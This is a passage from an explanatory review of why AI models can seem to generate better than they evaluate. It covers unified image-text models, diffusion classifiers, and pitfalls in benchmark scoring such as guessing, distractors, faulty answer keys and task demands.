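| OmniGen2 | 86.22 / 35.54 | 9.25 / 3.50 | 9.58 / 55.59 | 17.21 / 4.43 |

Across four categories, the 11 models did better with words than with pictures in 40 of 44 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions were BAGEL, Gemini and OmniGen2 in instruction following.

Gemini's lead there could easily be due to chance. The scores are consistent with a category of 94 questions, of which Gemini answered 61 correctly both ways, 8 only in words and 12 only in pictures. BAGEL's lead is less likely to be due to chance, since it answered 29% of the questions correctly only in pictures and 13% only in words.

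Even so, the reversal may come from how Wang and colleagues worded the task. In one item, the drawing prompt calls for an image with no fruit knife, while the text prompt calls for a description of the picture after someone removes the knife. Describing a picture that doesn't exist is an odd request, and one model described the original picture, with the knife still in it. OmniGen2 answered 86% of the world knowledge questions in words, so its 9.58% on this task is probably due more to confusion about the request than to poor vision.

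Some prompts also favoured drawing by including the answer. One physics question asks what happens to the water in a U-shaped tube when wind blows over the right side. The drawing prompt states that the water rises on the right, but the text prompt does not. If a model fails to draw that scene, the failure is therefore in its drawing rather than its physics.

UniWorld-V1's score of 92.74 for drawing world knowledge, far ahead of GPT-Image-1's, is also hard to believe. On GIR-Bench, which also tests drawings of real things, UniWorld-V1 scored 0.302 and GPT-Image-1 scored 0.689. The benchmarks use different subjects and scoring, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the reversed ranking.

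GapEval also doesn't test whether models can select or grade outputs. A model that names a mouse is still generating, just in text, and it never has to judge whether a drawing is right. The results therefore show that models express knowledge better in text than in images, but not whether they can judge their own pictures.

### What the gap score measures

Wang and colleagues summarize the difference between the two sides in a *gap score* from 0 to 100. They first estimate each model's ability in text and in images, using a statistical method from educational testing that allows for the difficulty of the task. If Δ is the difference between the two abilities, the basic score is

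G = |Δ| / (1 + |Δ|)

The gap score is an absolute value, so a model that is better at drawing gets the same score as one that is better with words by the same margin. A high score therefore can't show that a model generates better than it understands.

The final score also depends on how often the model gets both versions of a question right or wrong:

log-odds of final score = log-odds of G + 2f − 2s

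Here f is the share of questions the model fails both ways, and s is the share it answers correctly both ways. Suppose two models both have Δ = 0.25, which makes G 0.20. The first fails 80% of questions both ways and gets 5% right both ways, so its final score is 53 out of 100. The second fails 5% both ways and gets 80% right both ways, so its final score is 5. The difference between the two abilities is the same in each model, but the weaker model appears to have a gap about ten times as large.

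In the published results, the model OneCAT scored nearly the same on the counting questions in words (9.00) and in pictures (9.75), but its gap score was 62.33. The paired accuracies are much easier to interpret than the gap score.

### Training one side at a time

Wang and colleagues tested whether the answering and drawing sides of a model share knowledge. They taught three models false names for about 50 pairs of everyday objects, such as "rice cooker" for a microwave. They trained either the answering side or the drawing side and then tested both.

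Training a model on either understanding or generation often left the other almost unchanged. After training on questions, BAGEL scored 0.62 and OmniGen2 0.56 at giving the new names for familiar objects, but both still drew the objects much as before. Show-o, trained to draw the swapped objects, scored 0.89 at drawing them, but its answers changed little. When the researchers taught models about unfamiliar objects instead, slightly more of the training carried over to the other ability.

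The researchers conclude that the two sides store knowledge separately. Another explanation is that the training went in only one direction. Naming a pictured object goes from image to word, and drawing it goes from word to image. Text-only models have a similar problem with reversed questions. A model with a single store of knowledge might therefore also fail this test.

Training only one side of BAGEL destroyed the other, so the researchers mixed in the model's standard training data. That data may have reinforced the old names, which further complicates the result.

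### Knowledge that does not reach the picture

GIR-Bench includes a test with 300 animals, plants and places. Unified models recognised them in photographs 87% to 97% of the time. When the models drew them from indirect descriptions, the drawings scored 0.20 to 0.69 on how similar their features were to those of reference photographs. These scores aren't comparable with the recognition rates, because they measure similarity, and a good drawing from an unusual angle could lose marks.

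A better comparison keeps the scoring the same and changes only the prompt. Every model Li, Li and colleagues tested drew things better when the prompt named them than when it described them. Qwen-Image could draw New York's *Charging Bull* by name, but not from a description of it as a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989, now standing near the stock exchange.

A model that recognises the bull in a photograph may still be unable to identify it from that description, so some of these failures may occur before any drawing begins. In one case, however, BAGEL identified the subject correctly and still failed to draw it. The prompt described a famous text without quoting it, and BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing. The reasoning correctly identified the words as "I Have a Dream" and included a more explicit prompt, but the picture didn't contain the words. When the researchers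 copied that explicit prompt into a new request, BAGEL drew the words correctly, which suggests that the first attempt failed to carry the result of the reasoning into the picture.

Written reasoning sometimes helps. Another set of prompts describes the image as a puzzle, such as a photo of ducks and dogs with four animals and ten legs in total (three ducks and one dog). BAGEL drew the right numbers about 6% of the time without written reasoning and 25% with it. On the hidden quotations, though, its score fell from 0.163 to 0.120 with written reasoning.

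Li, Li and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the language model does the reasoning, while the image generator learned mainly to make realistic pictures. Second, the interface between them may compress a detailed plan into too few tokens. Third, the training data pairs finished captions with finished pictures, so it rarely shows how to get from a line of reasoning to an image. The "I Have a Dream" case fits all three, so it can't show which is responsible.

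Models also miss details in simple requests. *UniMore* (2026) reports that when a prompt named two objects and their colours, BAGEL drew both objects 88.5% of the time but got both colours right only 53.75% of the time. Asked for pink broccoli and a red sink, it drew green broccoli. BAGEL also missed details when describing images. It described three rocks with googly eyes but left out the largest one's colour and rough texture.

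A network's design can determine whether understanding or generation benefits from training on both, and so partly determines the direction of the gap between them. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that joint training improved understanding and harmed generation when all the weights were shared, but did the reverse when text and images had separate weights.

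Many developers now assume that these models usually understand images better than they generate them, and try to use that understanding to improve generation. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes several such methods, including SRUM, in which a model uses its image understanding to score the images it generates, and the scores guide further training. This can only work if the model judges images well enough for its scores to improve its generation.

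### Detail that the answering side misses

Although the answering side usually scores higher, it may have less visual information. Ru and colleagues tested this in six unified models with 2,084 pairs of nearly identical images that differed in one object, attribute, number or spatial relation. For each pair, they also made a control image by changing the same region by the same amount, but only in ways such as brightness, contrast or blur. They then measured how much each side's features changed.

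A response counted as strong if the meaningful change moved the features more than twice as far as the control did. On average, the drawing side alone responded strongly in 28.18% of cases, and the answering side alone in 2.48%. The drawing side led for every model and every kind of change, though BAGEL's lead on numbers was small (9.0% against 7.1%). Scrambling the images into small blocks reduced the drawing side's advantage in sensitivity every time, so it depends on the layout of the picture.

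This shows that the drawing side holds more information, which doesn't mean it understands more. In four of the six models, the "drawing side" was only the compressed code of the image, which has to change when the image does. The control images only partly solve this problem, because they kept the shapes in the picture, while many of the real edits changed them. So a code that registers new shapes would pass the test even if it didn't represent what they mean.

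A better test is whether the extra information helps a model answer questions. Ru and colleagues compressed the drawing side's features into 256 extra tokens and trained the answering side to use them. They tested this method on BAGEL, Janus-Pro and Lance with five sets of questions about images. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions in all 15 combinations of model and question set, by an average of 3.6 to 6.0 points per model. BAGEL averaged 49.7% originally, 53.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 59.6% with the extra tokens. One of its largest gains, from 39.3% to 47.1%, was on VStar-Bench, which tests whether models can see small details.

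The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the new component was first trained on a million additional images. But the consistent gains suggest that the answering side makes some of its mistakes because its encoder has already discarded details.

### Using an image generator as a classifier

Researchers can also test a generator's knowledge without asking it a question, using the visual version of direct probability measurement. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this with *diffusion models*, which learn to draw by removing noise from pictures. Suppose there are two captions, "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug".

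1. Add random noise to the picture: noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise, where a smaller a means more noise.
2. Give the model the noisy picture and the first caption, and have it predict the noise.
3. Measure the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.
4. Do the same for the second caption, with exactly the same noise.
5. Repeat with many samples and amounts of noise, and choose the caption with the lower average error.

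The right caption helps the model work out what lies under the noise, so its predictions improve. Bayes' rule turns this into a classification:

P(caption | picture) = P(picture | caption) × P(caption) / P(picture)

If the captions are equally likely beforehand, the best caption is the one that makes the picture most probable. Nobody can calculate that probability exactly for a diffusion model, but a lower average error roughly corresponds to a higher probability.

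Step 4 matters because the error depends far more on the noise than on the caption, as these invented figures show:

| Noise sample | Error with "mug in some grass" | Error with "grass in a mug" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.210 | 0.214 |
| Second | 0.340 | 0.343 |
| Third | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| Average | 0.233 | 0.237 |

The first caption scores better every time, by 0.003 to 0.005. If each caption were scored with its own noise, differences of up to 0.19 between samples would hide this gap.

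Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 2.0 with Winoground, a test in which two captions use the same words in a different order. A model must choose the right caption for each of two pictures, so guessing scores 25%. Stable Diffusion scored 38.5%, OpenCLIP 33.0% and people 89.5%. Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP use the same text encoder, so the generator's advantage probably came from how it connects words to pictures. But on ImageNet, where the task is to name a picture's main object from 1,000 options, OpenCLIP scored 76.8% and Stable Diffusion 61.4%. The method took about 1,000 seconds per ImageNet picture.

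Clark and Jaini (2023) developed a similar method in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero Shot Classifiers*. They tested Google's Imagen and CLIP on pictures in which an object had the wrong surface texture. Imagen made less than half as many errors as CLIP and relied more on shape, as people do.

### When better generators classify worse

A diffusion classifier uses the same model to draw and to choose between captions, unlike the pairing of Midjourney with CLIP. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) used this approach to revisit the 2023 paradox, testing three versions of Stable Diffusion on ten benchmarks. The newest version, 3-medium, judged positions better than any other model, including the CLIP models, but the generators were generally worse than CLIP at recognising objects and counting. Although 3-medium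 draws complex scenes much better than its predecessors, it averaged 39% on these tests, compared with 43% for earlier versions.

That looks like a generator that got better at generating images and worse at classifying them. To investigate, the researchers had each version generate images from set prompts, kept the images that three people approved, and tested every version on them. The versions did well on their own images, and the better generators were also better at classifying these (correlation 0.77). They did worse on images from other versions. Stable Diffusion 3-medium lost up to 38 points on images of two objects.

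Testing a generator on its own successful pictures is somewhat circular, because it had already followed those captions. But the result suggests that unfamiliar styles were part of the problem.

The other part was how the researchers combined the errors from different noise levels. With very little noise, the caption hardly affects the prediction. With a lot of noise, the model draws a new picture instead of reconstructing the original. Only the levels in between are informative, and for Stable Diffusion 3-medium that range was narrow. On some pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2.0, more than half of the noise levels gave no correct answers.

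Jeong and colleagues then used 5% of each dataset to learn which noise levels to rely on. Stable Diffusion 3-medium's score rose from 63% to 98% on a test of matching attributes to objects, and from 30% to 42% on a test of positions. With this adjustment, it beat the older versions. The model had most likely already learned the relevant distinctions, and the plain average had hidden them.

Diffusion classifiers also have weaknesses. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP on pictures of two objects. When shown a red strawberry and a yellow banana, a model may choose "a yellow strawberry" because the picture contains yellow. On questions like this with naturally coloured fruit, Stable Diffusion chose the other fruit's colour 64% of the time and answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 87% and 11% for OpenCLIP.

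Fathi and colleagues write that the generator was also more accurate in all five of their other categories, but in their figures it identified the right material or texture 7.9% of the time, compared with 25.9% for OpenCLIP. The generator also relied more on the background and was more easily misled by the size of objects and the order of words in the caption.

Stable Diffusion made the same mistake when generating images. Given a picture of a table and a round clock and the prompt "a square table and another object", it made the clock squarer and left the table mostly unchanged. In this case, the model failed at both drawing and classification, unlike a model that draws correctly what it can't recognise.

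### Generators that answer by drawing

In a newer approach, the generator draws its answer. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces Vision Banana, a version of Google's Nano Banana Pro trained with a small amount of vision-task data added to its usual mix. When asked to colour every skateboard pure yellow, it produces an image in which a simple program can find the yellow pixels and compare them with the correct outline. Earlier image and video generators could make similar pictures, but they often didn't follow the colour scheme closely enough for anyone to score them.

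Vision Banana matched or beat specialist systems that also had not trained on the test datasets. It scored 69.9 at labelling the parts of street scenes, compared with 65.2 for SAM 3, a leading system for outlining objects. A system trained on the street-scene dataset scored 84.2. Vision Banana was also slightly better than Depth Anything 3 at estimating distances (0.929 against 0.918).

The extra training barely changed how well the model generated and edited images. People preferred Vision Banana's images to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time, and its edits 47.8% of the time. Gabeur and colleagues therefore argue that Nano Banana Pro already had most of this visual knowledge, and that the new data mainly taught it how to present its answers. This is plausible given how little new data there was, though that data also included correct answers to the same kinds of task.

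The result is strong evidence against the idea that good image generators are poor at visual understanding. However, outlining objects and estimating distances are different from judging whether a picture fits a request. A model could outline a sheep and a lamp perfectly and still accept the picture as a match for a caption that puts the sheep on the wrong side of the lamp.

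## Whether generation and evaluation scores can be compared

How researchers test generation and evaluation can affect which one a model appears to do better. Some features of a test raise generation scores or lower evaluation scores, which can make a model appear to generate better than it evaluates when it doesn't. Other features have the opposite effect and can hide a real advantage in generation. Most of these effects have a known direction, and researchers can check for them.

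### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model writes the right answer to 65% of a set of questions and picks the right answer from four options 70% of the time. It seems to be five points better at selection, but some of its picks were lucky guesses. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, use a simple model of guessing. If a test taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random among n options, the expected score p is

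p = k + (1 − k)/n

Solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n) = (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60

This calculation gives the model a selection score of 60%, which is five points below its generation score instead of five points above.

Examiners can get the same result by deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer (70 − 30/3 = 60). Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace this rule to 1924 and list 20 others. Someone who knows half the answers on a test with five options per question has an expected score from −60% to 92%, depending on the rule. If the number of options varies between questions, the deduction must vary too. Under the formula in *MuseBench* (2026), a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer loses a third of a point with four options or a ninth with ten.

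Correcting for guessing can't change which of two models scores higher on selection if both answer every question on the same test. It matters when researchers compare selection scores with scores on open questions, where guessing rarely helps. The correction also magnifies sampling error. On 100 four-option questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points before correction and 6.1 after, so the five-point reversal in the example could easily be chance.

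### Ruling out wrong options

The formula assumes that test takers who don't know an answer guess blindly among all the options. Someone who can always rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, so a score of 70% would mean knowing only 40% of the answers. Ruling out wrong answers is a kind of judgment and arguably deserves credit in a test of evaluation, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the right answer.

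*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) measures how much models gain from eliminating wrong options. It combines the options from five four-option questions about the same passage into one list of 20 and asks models to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answers should score just as well, but one that relies on elimination has many more plausible options to rule out. The table adds a correction for blind guessing to some of the paper's results.

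| Model | Four options | Corrected | Pooled options | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 94 | 92.3% | 92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 77 | 69.0% | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 61 | 46.7% | 44 |

If the models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the two corrected scores would match. They nearly match for the strongest model, but Qwen2.5-7B loses 17 points. The usual correction therefore still gives weak models a lot of credit for eliminating wrong options, which could hide cases where a model generates better than it evaluates.

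Models may also find the right option from clues in how the options are written. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test where guessing would score 10%. Without that training, the same model scored 23%. These figures show that the clues exist, but they don't show that models use them when they can see the question. Anyone running a selection test can check for such clues by hiding the questions and measuring how far the score stays above chance.

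### Wrong options chosen to fool models

Hard distractors, the wrong options that models tend to choose, have the opposite effect. They lower selection scores but not generation scores, which can create a reversal. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023), for example, deliberately sampled wrong answers that were likely to fool models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) suggests that hard distractors could explain the results of *The Generative AI Paradox*, though the latter study created hard distractors for only two of its 13 text datasets.

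Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that using a stronger model to filter out easy questions lowered every model's score. On two datasets, the scores fell between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change the ranking.

Some filters target generation instead. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, left out any question that a leading model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This lowers generation scores directly and evaluation scores only indirectly, so evaluation looks better by comparison.

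Choosing questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. *CoverBench* (2024), a test of checking claims against documents, avoided this by looking for claims that at least two models misjudged when the documents were hidden. Nobody can verify a claim without the document, so these mistakes help identify misleading claims without favouring mislabelled ones.

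The simplest check is to report scores on random and hard distractors separately. Better distractors would come from the wrong answers that people and several different models give, sampled regardless of whether the model being tested mistakenly picks them.

### What counts as a right answer

An open question often has several right answers, while a multiple-choice question usually has one. Suppose a model knows that Chile has a Pacific coast but is unsure about the rest of South America. It can answer "Name a South American country with a Pacific coast" but may fail to choose Ecuador over Bolivia, Paraguay and Uruguay. Accepting any reasonable answer therefore favours generation and can raise the generation score above the evaluation score.

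One remedy is to mark open answers against the same key as the multiple-choice version. Chandak and colleagues did this by giving a second model the reference answer and asking whether the open answer matched it. On difficult mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with an automatic checker was 0.98 when it marked with the key and 0.72 when it marked without it, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When leading models marked ordinary-language answers without a key, more than 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers, which inflates generation scores.

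Matching works only if a question has one right answer and makes sense without the options. These requirements eliminated more than half of the questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the remaining GPQA questions, models scored more than 20 points lower when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from options. The best score for written answers was 60%, so that model must have chosen correctly at least 80% of the time. Correcting for guessing lowers the 80% to 73%, which is still higher than the model's score for written answers.

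Marking that rejects correct answers has the opposite effect from lenient marking: it lowers generation scores and can hide a reversal. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review answers marked wrong on benchmarks. In one benchmark problem about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the automatic marker gave the model no credit. After the researchers replaced the marking method and removed 13 of the 100 questions, the model's score on that benchmark rose from 26.5% to 90.2%.

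Errors in the answer key can lower both scores, but not equally. If a model answers 100 questions correctly and then approves all its answers, but the key is wrong on ten questions, its generation score is 90%. Judged by the key, it accepted all 90 right answers and all ten wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The model then appears to generate much better than it evaluates, even though it made no mistakes at either task.

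In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam as originally written. They revised 1,143 and left the other 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original statement or answer was wrong.

Faulty keys may also partly explain why using a judge to select answers helped so little in *FUSE* (2026). On 649 questions from this exam, a single attempt was right 52.1% of the time. Using the best individual judge, GPT-5.2, to choose among 50 candidate answers raised this to 53.5%, even though every question had at least one candidate that matched the key. If the key is wrong, a good judge will reject the candidate that matches it.

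An easy way to find bad keys is to review the questions that almost every model gets wrong. A study of statistics exams, also titled *Beyond Accuracy*, found two wrong keys this way. This check can't find keys that give models undeserved credit. The physics audit has the same problem on four of its six benchmarks, where the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every time.

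People may rate a generated answer highly because it is long or fluent, which would inflate the generation score. In the worker instructions for *The Generative AI Paradox*, one sample question is why a man went to a bar after a rough day. One answer is "Settle down", and the other is more than 60 words long. Workers judge which is "more correct", but they could easily choose the longer one because it explains more. Researchers can reduce this effect by matching the answers for length and asking about accuracy separately from preference.

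Agreement among raters doesn't rule out leniency. Pairs of workers in that study agreed 90% to 97% of the time, but most of the labels fell into one category. If two workers each approved 95% of answers at random, they would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

### Effort and format

Models may reason more on one task than on the other. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions than to open ones. The models typically tried to solve the problem first, then went back over the options if their answer wasn't there. This extra reasoning can raise selection scores and hide cases where a model generates better than it evaluates. If a model writes out its working when it solves a problem but has to grade a solution in one word, the difference favours generation instead. Researchers can check for these effects by giving both tasks the same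 limit on reasoning and seeing whether the gap in scores changes as the limit rises.

The order and labels of the options also affect selection scores. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) documents preferences for particular labels in older models, and removing the labels reduced the bias in most of them. If right answers are spread evenly across four options, a model that always picks "A" when it doesn't know the answer still scores 25% on those questions, the same as random guessing. The bias lowers the score when it overrides something the model knows, which makes the model look worse at selection than it is.

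Researchers can expose this by asking each question with the options in several orders. One method counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. A model that guesses at random would pass a four-option question 1 time in 256. But a model that is right 90% of the time in each order would pass only 66% of questions if its errors were independent, so this strict rule could itself make evaluation look worse than generation. Averaging accuracy over the orders avoids this problem.

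Selection prompts are also longer, and a model could do badly because it has more to read. Eltahir and colleagues tested this by keeping the long list of options but filling it with correct answers to unrelated questions. Every text model then did at least as well on the reading questions as it had with four options, so the length of the list was not the problem. Longer candidates, such as whole essays, might still lower scores.

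Testing a model in only one format can be misleading. When Eltahir and colleagues removed right answers from the pooled list, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions whose right answer was missing. When it was given the same questions separately, each with "none of these" as an option, the figure was 24%.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found similar variation in tests of whether models agree with their own work. Mistral Large's agreement with itself, corrected for chance, was perfect in one test (1.00) and far below chance in another, where it judged non-examples it had written (−0.44). *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports that asking 31 models to eliminate wrong options changed their ranking more than rewording the usual instructions did.

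### Extra demands and small models

Psychologists who study children distinguish the ability a test is meant to measure from the test's *task demands*, which are difficulties unrelated to that ability. A child may understand a story but answer a question about it incorrectly because she doesn't understand the question. Hu and Frank asked whether such demands affect weaker language models more than stronger ones.

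The researchers tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. None had been trained to follow instructions, and all are now out of date. Two experiments compared having the model write an answer with a forced choice, in which the researchers checked which of the supplied answers the model gave the highest probability. One used number patterns, and the other used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, how much is the coat? (It costs $1.50, not $3.) Two further experiments, on predicting words and judging grammar, compared asking the model for an answer with reading off its probabilities.

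Hu and Frank treated writing an answer and answering a direct question as the more demanding tasks. The extra demands hurt small models more in three of the four experiments: number patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046). The effect was not significant in the fourth, which used puzzles. Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten stages of its training, and the gap between the more and less demanding tasks narrowed as training went on.

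Part of the result on number patterns could come from guessing. Hu and Frank measured the gap as a difference in log-odds and didn't correct for guessing. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses between two options on the rest. Its forced-choice score is (1 + k)/2, and the gap is

ln[(1 + k)/(1 − k)] − ln[k/(1 − k)] = ln(1 + 1/k)

If a model guesses between two options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its evaluation accuracy will be higher than its generation accuracy. The difference in log-odds is 2.4 for a model that knows 10% of the answers and 0.8 for one that knows 80%. The gap therefore shrinks as models improve, even if neither task makes any extra demands, and the same is true with more than two options. The grammar and word experiments don't have this problem, because guessing either helps both sides of the comparison equally or doesn't help at all.

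Task demands can therefore bias a comparison in either direction. If writing an answer is harder for reasons unrelated to knowledge, generation scores will be too low and may hide a reversal. If the model struggles to understand a question about its answer, evaluation scores will be too low and may create one. In the second case, the reversal should shrink as models get larger, as it often does. But small models may also be worse at evaluation itself, so this trend alone doesn't show that task demands cause the reversal.

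### Training exposure and human baselines

A model may have seen the test questions during training. This can push its generation scores above its evaluation scores if it helps the model recall answers more than judge them. It could also raise scores for selecting answers, if the model has memorised that the answer to a particular question is "C". One check is to compare the gap between generation and evaluation scores on old questions with the gap on new questions of similar difficulty. If generation scores are higher than evaluation scores only on the old questions, memory is the likely cause.

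Human baselines raise other problems. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, different people supplied the generation and selection scores. The test takers were the 130 crowd workers who did best in a paid qualification round, so they weren't a random sample.

The human scores on the text selection tests were also majority votes of three workers. If each worker is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time:

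0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

GPT-4 had no such panel. This favours people and can create or enlarge a human-relative reversal. Researchers could check for this effect by scoring the workers individually or giving the model three votes as well.

### Which reversals survive

Some of the largest reversals fail these checks. GPT-4 scored far higher at solving school mathematics problems than at assessing solutions, but the two tasks were marked very differently. It also appeared weak at grading trivia answers, largely because one model's answers were messy.

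Other findings hold up better, such as the multi-verse state, in which models produce the new version of a changed fact but also accept the old one. They almost always produce the new answer, which guessing can't explain. The old answer is a hard distractor, but the test is meant to measure whether a model still accepts it. The main remaining doubt is whether the two answers conflict.

Models' answers to questions about grammar can also be compared with the probabilities they assign, because both measurements use the same pairs of sentences. Differences in topic, length or the choice of distractors therefore can't explain the mismatch between the two, though the demands of answering a question might.

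GPT-4 scored 19% on summaries with hard distractors, or −8% after correction for guessing, so guessing makes the result look better than it is. GPT-4 may still have scored low because it preferred its own style. The evidence that people understood GPT-4's passages better than GPT-4 did is stronger, though using majority votes may have exaggerated the difference.

Task demands may explain why a model gives a bad verdict, but they don't make the verdict more accurate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 900 right, and then checks its work. It approves 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The approved answers then include 855 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so 6.6% of them are wrong. A probe of the model's internal activity might identify most of those 60, but someone who sees only the verdicts still receives all 60 as approved answers.

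Mancoridis and Hitzig note that many automated systems depend on such verdicts, as when a coding agent reviews its own changes. Making a model agree with itself more often may not help. In a medical test, they found that more consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified, even after controlling for benchmark performance. The correlation is worth taking seriously, but it is not settled because the test included only ten models. A general tendency to approve could also contribute to both the consistency and the repeated mistakes.

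### A fair test

A test that avoids most of these problems is feasible, at least for questions with short answers:

1. Write new questions that have one right answer and make sense without options. Have experts check every key, including the keys to questions that models seem to get right.
2. Collect open answers from people and several models. For each question, take one right answer and one wrong answer that someone actually gave, and rewrite them in the same style and at the same length.
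3. Have each model answer every question and judge the candidates in separate conversations, with the same limit on reasoning. Repeat with a higher limit.
4. Test judgment in several formats. The model should grade equal numbers of right and wrong answers one at a time, choose between pairs in both orders, and choose from longer lists that sometimes lack a right answer.
5. Have each person answer half of the questions and judge candidates for the other half, under equal time limits. A second group does the same with the halves swapped, so that nobody judges a question they have just answered.
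6. Mark open answers against the key and correct the other scores for guessing. For each model, report how many questions it got right both ways, only by generating, only by evaluating, and neither way.

To test for a human-relative reversal, researchers would compare the model with people whose generation scores match its own. They should use one set of questions to choose those people and another to compare them with the model. Otherwise, some people will match the model only because they by chance scored higher or lower than usual.

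The test also needs to be large. Suppose a model scores 65% at generation and gets the same corrected score when choosing between pairs. With 600 questions, the 95% range for the difference is about 7 points either way if errors on the two tasks are independent. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 1,250 questions, or fewer if the model tends to fail the same questions on both tasks.

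## Why training could make generation outrun evaluation

*The Generative AI Paradox* offers three explanations for why a model might generate better than it understands. They concern the training objective, the training text and developers' choices. Later researchers have added a fourth, that reinforcement learning rewards models for solving problems but not for judging solutions. The evidence for all four is mixed, and a proof by Kalai and colleagues seems to imply the opposite, that generating is harder than evaluating.

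### Training to reproduce text

In pretraining, the loss for a text x made of tokens w₁ to wₙ is

−log p̂(x) = −log p̂(w₁) − log p̂(w₂ | w₁) − … − log p̂(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where p̂ is the probability the model assigns. Training lowers the average of this loss over the training texts. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 90% adds 0.11.

West and colleagues point out that this objective directly rewards reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. The same is true of judgment. Training text contains verdicts, such as a teacher's mark after a pupil's answer, and predicting them takes some judgment, but they are rare. If one token in 10,000 were a right-or-wrong verdict, a model that went from guessing these verdicts to predicting them perfectly would lower its average loss by only about 0.00007 per token (0.69/10,000).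 Lowering its loss on every other token by 0.01 would reduce the average more than 100 times as much.

Evaluation could also help a model predict text indirectly. For example, noticing that a step in a proof is wrong could help it predict that the author will correct the step two lines later.

Next-token training doesn't always teach models to generate before they can evaluate. If the explanation were right in general, models trained only on statements should learn to produce facts before they can judge them, but Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to judge invented facts before they could produce them.

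### Models with a different objective

Jiang and colleagues compared models to see whether the training objective had an effect. Most had learned by next-token prediction, and these gained little or nothing from selecting among their own answers. They then tested Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, two open models from Google with 11 and 20 billion parameters. Flan-T5 learned by *span corruption*, which means filling in missing pieces of a text. Flan-UL2 learned from a mixture of similar tasks.

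| Model | TriviaQA: random answer → selected answer | TruthfulQA: random answer → selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 28.7 → 34.5 | 20.1 → 26.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 52.7 → 56.9 | 31.3 → 36.1 |
| Largest gain by a next-token model | 53.2 → 56.4 | 26.8 → 28.9 |

The Flan models gained about 5 points on both sets of questions, more than any next-token model. In mathematics they gained only about 1 point on one set and half a point on the other, and their scores for following general instructions hardly changed.

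Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions, because the two groups of models also differed in their pretraining data and in other parts of the process. Tuning differed too, since Google had trained both Flan models further on collections of instructions, which often include classification tasks that resemble selection. Instruction tuning didn't reliably help the next-token models select, but their developers used different data. The Flan models' sets of candidate answers may also have contained both right and wrong answers more often, which would have left more to gain from selection.

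A bigger problem with using this result to support the explanation in *The Generative AI Paradox* is that filling in missing text also trains a model to reproduce what people wrote. It rewards judgment no more directly than predicting the next token does. The two objectives differ mainly in whether the model can use the text after the gap. So even if the objective did cause the Flan models' gains, the reason wouldn't be that it rewards judgment instead of reproduction. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same text, tune them on the same instructions, and change only the objective.

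### Many authors in one model

A model learns from text by a huge number of authors, though people often talk to it as if it were one person. West and colleagues suggest that, because of this training, models produce what is typical of the whole body of text rather than what any one author would consistently say. They also suggest that models favour style and the general shape of a document over the details needed to answer questions about it.

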